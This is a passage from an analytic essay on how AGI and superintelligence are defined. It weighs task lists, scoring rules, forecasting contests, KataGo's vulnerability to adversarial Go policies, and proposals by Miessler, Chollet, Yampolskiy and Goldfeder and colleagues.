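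They then extended several trends. The trend in how well AI chooses and interprets experiments reaches the level of a SAR by the end of 2027. Another, based on employees' reports of how much AI increases their output, reaches that level in mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulations that match the new estimate of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

This evidence bears much more directly on the SAR than on the TED-AI because it comes from AI research. A system that was superb at designing training runs might still be mediocre at negotiating a lease or diagnosing a rash. The 2025 model came with the caveat that its conversion from research ability to general ability was very rough. This is one reason the wide range of 35–65% seems appropriate.

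Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He uses "superintelligence" for both a SAR and a TED-AI, and says that people who forecast it typically mean AI that can do "approximately all of the things better than you". Neither milestone would meet the AI Futures Project's own definition of superintelligence. A TED-AI slightly better than the best human at everything would still have to widen its lead to twice the gap between that person and a median professional. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder, the first milestone in the series, to an ASI within one year, and a 60% chance within three years.

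## Which tasks a superintelligence must be better at

Nearly every definition of superintelligence requires a machine to outperform humans at most things people do, so being far better than the best human at chess is not enough. Bostrom's 2014 definition covers "virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) charts a hypothetical system of this kind that outperforms humans in 17 of 20 domains. Whether the three exceptions are acceptable depends on which domains they are and who chose the 20.

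### What "virtually" excuses

Few people would call 17 out of 20, or 85%, "virtually all". But such a percentage has no fixed meaning until someone divides human activity into domains. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mentions two lists that researchers could use, an American one with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. A system that outperformed humans on 95% of each list would fall short on about 12 of the American activities and 700 of the European skills. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level, which could count as success in three domains or in one.

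A percentage also gives every failure the same weight. Hardly anyone would care if a system's only weaknesses were limericks, crosswords and wine labels. But a system that was weak at memory, planning and telling truth from falsehood would probably not do well in the other 17 domains either.

"Virtually" makes more sense as an allowance for particular kinds of task. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, leave no room to outperform a competent human. In others, the result depends on who does them. However intelligent it was, a machine could not testify in place of a woman who saw an accident. Excluding these tasks seems harmless, but excluding a task merely because the system is bad at it would make the definition meaningless.

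### Whose interest counts

Even if human interests should determine which tasks count, people's interests differ. OpenAI's charter counts only "economically valuable" work, which excludes raising one's own children. The "Levels of AGI" scale also counts tasks with social or artistic value, according to *Defining AI Agents*.

The tasks people want done also change over time. Software debugging, for example, wasn't one of them in 1900. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the range to tasks of "current and future human interest". Including future interests is fairer to a system that opens up new fields, but testers can't list tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

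Another option is to use the tasks that people give to AI. Morris and colleagues (2026) consider this useful for policymakers but warn that such a list would be unstable, since AI changes what each task is worth. The list would probably also make AI look more capable than it is, because people soon stop giving it tasks it does badly.

### Physical skill, social skill, taste and moral judgement

Most authors leave physical skill out. The "Levels of AGI" ladder counts it as adding to a system's generality but doesn't require it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, defines superintelligence more broadly, as systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". It criticises the term "AGI" because a system could threaten national security and still not qualify if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. The same objection applies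 to its own definition of superintelligence, unless "virtually all" allows exceptions for such tasks. Limiting the definition to cognitive work avoids this problem but covers only part of some jobs. For example, a machine might choose the right operation more reliably than any surgeon but be physically unable to perform it.

Social skill is cognitive work, and Bostrom's 1998 definition includes it by name, but it is hard to separate from the person who has it. Even if readers who don't know the author prefer a machine's letter of condolence to any human's, a widow might still prefer a clumsy letter from a friend. The blind comparison seems right for a definition of intelligence, since the friend's advantage is not a skill.

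Taste is harder to compare because there is often no way to settle who is right. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move, now famous as "Move 37", that went against centuries of conventional wisdom. AlphaGo won the game, so the experts revised their opinion. A novel has no final score, so if critics disliked one written by a machine, it would be hard to show whether the machine's taste was worse or better than theirs.

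People disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, but testers could still score parts of moral judgement, such as noticing who a plan would harm or applying a principle consistently. A system could do these things better than any ethicist and still behave badly. Definitions based on performance seem to require at most the skill, not good behaviour.

### An average or a minimum

Once there is a list of tasks, someone has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a system takes ten tests, each scored so that the best human gets 100.

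| Task | System's score |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 190 |
| Writing software | 180 |
| Legal research | 155 |
| Reading medical scans | 150 |
| Translating | 140 |
| Teaching | 110 |
| Designing buildings | 105 |
| Forecasting | 105 |
| Negotiating | 95 |
| Keeping track of a client's affairs for a year | 20 |

The system's average score is 125, so it is well ahead of the best humans if strengths can offset weaknesses. Its lowest score is 20, so it fails if one weakness is enough to disqualify it. A requirement to be better at "virtually all" tasks falls between these two rules. The system is better at 80% of the tasks, so it passes if "virtually all" means at least 80% and fails if it means at least 90%.

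The average can rise most where the system least needs to improve. If its theorem-proving score rose from 190 to 390, the average would rise by 20 points. If its score for keeping track of a client rose from 20 to 60, the average would rise by only 4, though a client would surely notice that improvement more. The average also depends on how testers divide the list. If they split software into five programming languages and the system scored 180 in each, its average would rise to about 141 even though the system hadn't changed.

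Adding a duplicate task doesn't change the minimum, but adding a new one can lower it and can never raise it. On a list of 14,000 skills, one trivial skill could decide the verdict. A system could also fail by chance. If it had a 99% chance of passing each of 232 tests, and the results were independent, it would pass them all only about 10% of the time (0.99²³² ≈ 0.10).

One compromise is to count any score above 100 as 100 before averaging. The invented system then gets 91.5. It can reach 100 only by matching the best human at everything, because scores above 100 no longer offset scores below it. The average still shows how close the system is to that level.

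Genewein and colleagues use both approaches. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted average, so a system could raise its score without improving at its weakest task. Their informal definition of ASI uses the phrase "virtually all", which is closer to setting a minimum for every task.

A strength can sometimes make up for a weakness. A program with a poor memory, for example, can take notes and reread them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. But our invented system's skill at proving theorems doesn't help a client whose instructions it has forgotten, even though that skill would still raise its average score.

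The best rule also depends on the kind of work. *On Jaggedness*, a personal essay, points out that a single success is enough in some fields, while a single failure is unacceptable in others. If a program fails at a proof 999 times and succeeds once, a proof checker can discard the failures and the theorem is proved. But if a program gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, that one answer may kill someone. Since a superintelligence is supposed to be better at both kinds of work, its definition needs something closer to a minimum than an average.

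### Chess, AlphaFold and other savants

Any definition that requires a superintelligence to outperform humans in many fields excludes chess programs and AlphaFold. Sotos calls a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains a "savant", a category that also includes pocket calculators. He rejects the name "narrow superintelligence", partly because it corrupts Bostrom's definition.

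Sotos's two categories leave a large gap. A system that greatly outperformed people in half of the 20 domains would have too many strengths to be a savant and too few to be a superintelligence. But he draws a useful conclusion from the range of tasks: because a superintelligence must excel at everything, including biotechnology, software that excels at biotechnology must exist first. Strictly, the argument shows only that such software can't arrive later, since one system might master many fields at once. Still, what people fear a superintelligence could do in one field may become possible before a superintelligence exists.

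### Forecasting

Even within a single field, forecasting, it was hard to say in 2026 whether AI was better than people. The website Metaculus runs a forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to both. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot called laertes led on August 20 with 661 points, followed by two humans with 621 and 588. Bots held five of the top ten places.

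Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
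|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A bot could lead the Cup while the team comparison ended in a tie because the contests measure different things. The Cup is open to anyone, and answering a lot of questions seems to matter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group. Bots can keep answering questions without getting bored, which is a real advantage but not quite the same as good judgement. The team comparison instead scores professionals and bots on the same questions, of which there were 99 in spring 2026, according to *FutureEval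 Spring Results*.

When Wilson ranked the professionals and bots individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. With 274 bots, luck might have put one of them at the top. None got there, which suggests that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead. So AI was ahead of the Cup's human entrants in August, level with a professional team and behind the best individuals.

The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar on its own benchmark in July. Its article, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Parity is a large improvement for systems that were losing badly a year earlier, but it isn't superiority. On this evidence, forecasting would still have to count as one of the exceptions covered by "virtually".

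### Go programs that lose to weaker players

Even in Go, which seemed a much clearer case, a program far better than any professional can lose most of its games to an opponent trained to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

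Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

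These results also undermine Elo ratings, which worked well for chess. Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. But KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no set of ratings could predict all three results.

Whether the Go program KataGo counts as superhuman depends on its opponents. It wins practically every game against people who play normally, but a person who knows a particular trick for beating it can win nine times out of ten. KataGo therefore falls short of the top level in "Levels of AGI", which requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. It would even fail to qualify as "weakly superhuman" on Arbital's definition, which requires a system to beat every human most of the time.

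KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to one updated version. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

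| Defence | New adversaries' best win rate | Win rate when the program examined 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that people had chosen | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against newly improved adversaries | 90% | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | 78% |

KataGo's defences increased the compute needed to attack it, and training against any one fixed attack was effective and took little compute. But the defences didn't generalise to new attacks, even though most of these were variations on the same ring, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid.

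Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that combines a design suited to small patches of the board with one suited to the whole board. It lowered the estimated probability that the attack would work from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 games from the original study and didn't train a new adversary against the network, the test that the other defences failed.

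Human champions may also have blind spots that no one has found, because nobody can copy a champion and practise against the copy for millions of games. This is a good reason not to require perfection. But KataGo's weakness in the ring positions still matters, because an ordinary amateur handles them better than KataGo does.

Language models have similar weaknesses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to one that looks almost the same. A high average score in a field, even a superhuman one, can hide such failures. If "better than humans at Go" means better against every opponent, even a narrow claim of superiority requires testing worst-case performance as well as average performance.

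### Why there may be no single arrival date

If every score of the invented system rises by 20% a year, the date it becomes superintelligent depends entirely on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | When the system qualifies |
|---|---|
| Its average exceeds 100 | 15 months ago |
| It wins at 80% of tasks | 3 months ago |
| It wins at 90% of tasks | In about 3 months |
| It wins at every task | In almost 9 years |

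Two forecasters could agree about every score and trend and still give dates ten years apart because they define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from such differences in definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that there is no clear point at which AGI has been achieved, and recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities instead.

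The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues keeps the idea of AGI but redefines it as a "floor", the level a system reaches across all its skills, above which some abilities rise in spikes. To measure the unevenness, they first express each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and cut off anything beyond 3 in either direction. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of those numbers:

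J = √( Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

where zᵢ is the result on task i, z̄ is the average result and N is the number of tasks. They illustrate it with two of Google's models on two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both skills, and the gap between them is smaller because the weaker one improved more. Two tests are far too few to describe a whole system, as the paper acknowledges. The human averages also come from different groups, experts for the mathematics test and people in general for the visual test.

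The index doesn't measure how able a system is. A system that was equally bad at everything would score 0. So would one that was more than 3 standard deviations above the human average at everything, even if it was barely past that mark in law and far past it in physics. A superintelligence could therefore be extremely uneven by other measures. The definition depends on whether its weakest ability is above human ability.

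Morris and colleagues argue that forecasters who track only a system's weakest abilities will miss important events, because a system that excelled at the right tasks could transform society long before it was an AGI. They still expect some minimum level in other abilities to matter. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but couldn't plan or remember anything would probably change little. Their argument seems right, so even a precise date for superintelligence may be a poor guide to when the largest effects will begin.

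### Could the gaps close together?

The nine-year wait in the example depends on each skill improving separately, which may not happen. Morris and colleagues accept that uneven profiles might be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself the skills it lacked. The invented system's worst weakness is that it can't keep track of anything for a year. If it could, it might also learn from each negotiation and soon surpass the best human negotiator. Both gaps would then close at about the same time, and forecasters would only need to watch how quickly the system learns new tasks.

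Some gaps do close quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". By August 2026, according to de Neufville, forecasting agents had mastered the same puzzle. This doesn't show that the systems overcame the weakness by learning quickly, since their developers may have trained them to count letters.

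Learning also depends on feedback, which comes very slowly in some kinds of work. A teacher may not know for twenty years whether she chose the right approach for a difficult child, and even a machine that learned instantly would have to wait as long, unless it could learn from old records. Morris and colleagues themselves expect AI to remain better at some tasks than others.

KataGo is a reason for caution here, because it had perfect feedback and an enormous number of practice games and still missed something that a novice can learn from a short explanation. But this argument is about systems that can learn from an explanation and while they play, and KataGo can do neither. After losing a ring of stones once, a person would ask what had gone wrong and watch for rings in the next game. Researchers could test a general system by showing it one such defeat and then checking whether it can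 defend against variations it has never seen.

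## Why definitions are tied to human performance and human needs

A definition of superintelligence can use human performance as the standard, as when a machine has to beat the best chemist, and it can use human interests to choose the tasks, as when only paid work counts. Most definitions do both, but a definition can do only one, and the Legg-Hutter score does neither. "A machine that can cure most cancers" specifies a task that people care about without comparing the machine with doctors. A contest at reciting random digits would compare machines with people, but on a task that few people care about.

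### Miessler's argument

The plainest case for doing both comes from Miessler. In the podcast *A Possible Path to ASI*, Miessler complains that most definitions of AGI and ASI are too technical to be useful, and says that a good one should make it obvious why anyone should care. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A definition should pick out what people have to make decisions about.
2. With advanced AI, people have to make decisions about its effects on work, invention and safety.
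3. Those effects depend on whether AI does better than people at work that people need, not on how it works inside.
4. So we should define AGI and ASI by comparing AI with people at that work.

Miessler talks mostly about work and invention. He worries about a billion knowledge workers, and he considers new ideas and products the most important things intelligence produces. *Keep the Future Human* applies similar reasoning to safety. It accepts that there is no single "human level", because people differ so much, but still uses terms such as AGI because they mark thresholds in AI's effects on society. One of its examples is a criminal gang whose AGI spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at once.

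People who face different decisions can reasonably prefer different definitions. An employer has to decide whom to hire, while a researcher has to decide what to build next and might prefer a definition based on learning. Miessler accepts this, and says he prefers his own definition because he cares more about humans than about computer science.

A definition based on effects is also hard to apply to an AI system on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, agree that AI would obviously matter if it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. But they regard outperforming people in this way as a fact about the world, not about the software. An AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless it is allowed to run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think we shouldn't allow. The same program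 might therefore qualify as AGI in one country and not in another. Miessler's hopes for invention raise the same problem, since he calls testing new ideas the hardest part. If two companies had the same AI but only one had a laboratory, the other couldn't find out which of its new drugs worked.

One solution is to count what AI could do if people allowed it. The expert surveys described in AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014, later updated) include the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". The definition then depends on what a system can do, but a system can meet it without having the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. If they are right, a system could meet the definition years before most workers noticed any difference.

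### Functional and technical AGI

Miessler (2025) bases his claim that the inner workings don't matter on a distinction between two kinds of AGI. In *Functional vs. Technical AGI*, he describes functional AGI as a system that can replace a knowledge worker from 2022, and technical AGI as one that can apply what it has learned to challenges it has never seen. He thinks functional AGI matters more and will probably come first. A functional AGI might be 319 separate models coordinated so well that they only appear to have general ability, but the worker would still lose her job.

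*We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI* (2026) renames the two types Soft AGI and Hard AGI. It also raises the standard for the technical kind, which must now do most cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. This standard is close to many definitions of ASI.

How the system works doesn't matter to someone it has already replaced, but it matters to an employer who wants to know whether the system will still be able to do the job next year. Miessler's own list of what functional AGI must do includes changing direction when the scope of a project changes. Suppose two systems pass a test of every task in a job on the first day. One can do only the tasks its developers prepared it for, while the other can learn new tasks as they come up. If new tasks replace 2% of those in the job each month, after a year the first system can do only about 78% of the job (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), while the second can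 still do all of it.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why such a test can't tell them apart. Developers can give a system skill at a task they know about in advance by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice data. Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a vast number of situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything unfamiliar.

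OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It learned from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It also worked with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its starting knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are.

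Miessler could keep his definition and lengthen the test. A system that can do only 78% of a job after a year has not replaced the worker. Its inner workings would then be evidence about how it will perform, not part of what "AGI" means. This seems the best version of his view, but he would have to concede that people who make decisions about AI need to know more than how well it performs today. An employer can stop using a system that fails at something new, but a regulator may have to decide whether to allow its release before anyone has seen it fail.

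### Large effects without matching people

AI could also have large effects without doing better than people. AI Impacts imagines machines that put every hairdresser out of work by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. On the other hand, if a few diners insisted on human waiters, AI would not have fully replaced waiters, but the remaining jobs would hardly matter to AI's overall effect.

An AI that could do everything a person can, but cost ten billion dollars a year to run, would take nobody's job. AI Impacts points out that it might still be dangerous, for example if it acquired resources illegally. A definition for economists should therefore include a limit on cost, while one for safety researchers perhaps should not.

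The term "transformative AI" avoids some of these problems by referring directly to the size of the effect. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a term for AI that could change the world while lacking many human abilities. His more detailed definition includes any of the following:

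- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that leads to such a change.
- AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology based on AI that is itself the main cause of such a change.

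Readers often underestimate how large a change this means. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the two world wars.

Other authors use the term for smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations despite having very few uses. They recommend distinguishing between an irreversible change in one important area, the effects of a widely used technology such as electricity, and a change as large as the industrial revolution. Yampolskiy similarly thinks that AI would only need to surpass people in a few strategic fields to be dangerous.

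Miessler's argument supports one half of his conclusion better than the other. These examples count against using human performance as the threshold, because AI can have large effects even if it is worse than people or better than them at only a few things. The examples are still consistent with selecting tasks by human interests, since haircuts and wars are on the list only because people care about them.

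Still, it is hard to define such AI without referring to human performance. Karnofsky's detailed definition refers to the work of scientists and to most of the world's jobs. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of all economically useful work, even if it consists of narrow systems. Forecasters can at least try to count jobs, whereas it might take decades to confirm that a change was as large as the industrial revolution.

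Toner suggests naming the event one expects to change the world, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Such milestones meet Miessler's requirement that a definition show why we should care, and nobody has to decide whether AI is better than people at everything else to use them.

### Tasks that no human can learn

Yampolskiy objects that human ability is too narrow a standard for general intelligence. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things either. This example doesn't apply to definitions that require "at least" human-level ability, but his main argument does.

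By one definition, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Computer programs have learned to estimate what people look like from their voices, to predict from retinal images whether someone smokes, and to work out passwords from the sound of typing. If no unaided human could learn to do this, humans are not general, and a machine limited to human abilities would not be general either.

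Perhaps people could learn some of these skills if they practised for long enough. Yampolskiy proposes estimating how long learning a skill would take at the speed of the human brain. If it would take more than 120 years, nobody can learn the skill in a lifetime.

He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain is built to treat neighbouring fibres as carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A program whose design ignored the order of its inputs would learn equally well from scrambled and normal pictures, but it couldn't use the order in normal pictures to help it learn. The assumption that makes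 us bad at seeing scrambled pictures therefore probably makes us better at ordinary vision.

This is a problem for Yampolskiy's own definition, since assumptions that help with some tasks hurt with others. He replies that an AI could contain many algorithms and choose the right one for each task. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that a learner also needs assumptions about which assumptions to adopt, and that it can't get those from experience. A machine could learn a much wider range of tasks than humans can and still be unable to learn some that another machine could.

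If "AGI" means a machine that can learn anything learnable, there is no gap between AGI and superintelligence, but there is an equally large one between human-level AI and AGI. Yampolskiy's conclusion that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing therefore settles only a question about words, though he says it settles the debate about how quickly one would follow the other. Engineers would still have to get from human-level AI to AGI, and the definition doesn't establish how long that would take.

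### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun is also one of four authors who want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), begins by arguing that people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, so we find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people. We think of ourselves as general because we can't perceive most of the tasks we are bad at.

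Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, rejected this argument when LeCun made it on a podcast in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess.

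Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. If a chess program examines ten million positions before it moves, a person doing the same calculation by hand, at one position a minute, would need 19 years without a break. What someone could do with unlimited time is not very relevant to comparisons between people and machines. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive. Even if human abilities cover a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, they cover far more than a chess program's do.

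Goldfeder and colleagues then test existing definitions of AGI against three criteria. A definition must describe something possible, be general if it claims to be, and give researchers a way to measure progress.

| Definition | What is wrong with it, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Not possible: nothing with finite resources can be good at every computable task |
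| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not general: a well-educated adult is a specialist |
| Chollet | Not general: he admits that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI's charter | Not measurable: testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The charge against Legg and Hutter seems unfair, because their score is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The complaint about generality is largely about wording. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording matters, because people who believe that humans are general will try to imitate humans. That may be a good reason to stop saying "AGI", but it doesn't affect "superintelligence", because a machine can be better than people at everything they do even if people are specialists.

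One argument for specialised AI is that resources are limited. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. Another is based on the "no free lunch" theorem, from which *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), like Chollet, concludes that generality is always relative to a range of tasks. But human work covers a limited range of tasks, and skills at some of them help with others.

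Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to allocate. A specialist system gets all 100 for one task, while a generalist gets 10 for each of ten tasks, including the specialist's. If the tasks have nothing in common, the generalist is far behind at the specialist's task. But if half of the training for each task also helps with the other nine, the generalist has the equivalent of 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 units for every task. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help in this way, but point out that it can also do harm when the tasks conflict.

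In this example the specialist is still better, and an AI that only predicts protein structures may always do so better than one that also does unrelated tasks. But definitions of ASI compare a machine with people, not with the best specialist machine. If the best person at each task performs as well as a machine with 40 units of training on it, the generalist surpasses people at all ten tasks.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which they measure by how quickly a system acquires new skills. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Unlike most definitions of ASI, this one doesn't require a system to be good at anything yet. A system that had learned no law or medicine would still be an SAI if it could learn to surpass the best lawyers and doctors.

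The emphasis on learning is an improvement because it includes the ability to deal with new tasks, which a test of existing skills can miss. But the definition is still tied to both human performance and human needs. The system has to "exceed humans", and tasks that humans can't do count only if they have "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues leave that word undefined, mentioning economic value and the agreement of society as possible meanings. Like other definitions that cover every human task, theirs also needs an exception for noughts and crosses, which humans can already play perfectly.

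Speed of learning is also an incomplete measure. Suppose program A reaches a grandmaster's level at chess in a day, after ten million practice games, and program B takes a week but needs only a thousand games. A is faster, but B learns much more from each game and would probably be the better choice for learning surgery, where practice is scarce. Chollet's measure accounts for the amount of experience. Both measures need a standard of skill for judging when learning is complete, and for most work the obvious standard is a competent person's.

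### Chollet's defence of human-centred tests

Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised, but he draws the opposite conclusion about how to test AI. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general. But even a fit person couldn't survive on Venus, because the human body suits only a tiny part of the universe. It can still do much more than evolution prepared it for, such as climbing Everest or playing basketball.

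A test of fitness has to begin with a range of activities, because nobody can measure fitness for every possible environment. Chollet argues that the same is true of intelligence, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He adds that we probably wouldn't recognise intelligence whose range had nothing in common with ours. For example, an octopus's camouflage is complex and adaptable, but few people regard it as a sign of intelligence.

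Goldfeder and colleagues accept most of Chollet's definition but reject his use of human performance as the benchmark. They point out that AI systems can surpass people by practising against themselves, without imitating anyone. This is a good reason not to train every system on human examples, but it has little to do with how to test systems. Researchers can still measure a self-taught chess program against a grandmaster.

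Chollet seems to go too far in saying that we can assess only human tasks. People can't work out a speaker's face from their voice, but they can easily compare a program's picture of the face with a photograph. We can test abilities that no human has, as long as we are interested in the task and can recognise success.

Chollet's approach continues in the ARC-AGI tests, which are designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the newest version, the AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment, figure out how it works and what the goal is, and then reach that goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the AI takes at each level compared with a baseline from human players. This measures learning more directly than an exam would, because the actions the AI takes while figuring out what to do also count.

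The test is less suitable for measuring superintelligence. An AI can score at most 115% on a level, however few actions it takes, and at most 100% overall, so the test could show that a system learns these games as efficiently as people do but could hardly distinguish a system slightly better than people from one a hundred times better. Such tests can also become too easy. By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that leading models were approaching human scores on the previous version, with Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. It warned that much of the improvement might come from huge amounts of artificial training data, which Chollet had described in 2019 as a way to raise a system's skill without making it better at learning.

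### Weighting tasks by human interest

Genewein and colleagues mention the option of limiting tests to tasks of present and future human interest, which is a compromise between human tasks and all possible tasks. A test could exclude all other tasks or only give them less weight. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and people want only ten of them done. System X scores 0.9 on those ten and 0.2 on the rest, while system Y scores 0.3 on the ten and 0.4 on the rest. System X has the higher average if only the ten tasks count, but system Y does if all 1,000 count equally.

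| How the tasks count | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 count equally | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Only the ten count | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Each of the ten counts 1,000 times as much as each other task | 0.84 | 0.31 |

If all the tasks count equally, Y wins because of tasks that nobody wants done. Excluding those tasks or giving them less weight reverses the result. Genewein and colleagues note that excluding tasks would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is optimal. Giving them less weight also has a practical advantage, because people may later find a use for them. For example, before a program could tell from a picture of the retina whether a patient smokes, few doctors would have listed that as a task.

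This answers much of Yampolskiy's objection, since tasks that no human can do still count if people want them done. Human interests determine which tasks matter most, but someone still has to choose the weights, and Genewein and colleagues keep human performance as the threshold for ASI. A system can meet that threshold without doing people any good, since some of the work people want done, such as designing weapons, is meant to harm others.

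## Definitions that require superintelligence to serve people

Since 2025, Microsoft and Meta have each promoted a term for superintelligent AI that serves people. Requiring a system to serve people is different in kind from measuring it against human performance or human interests, because the requirement concerns what the system does with its abilities.

### Humanist superintelligence

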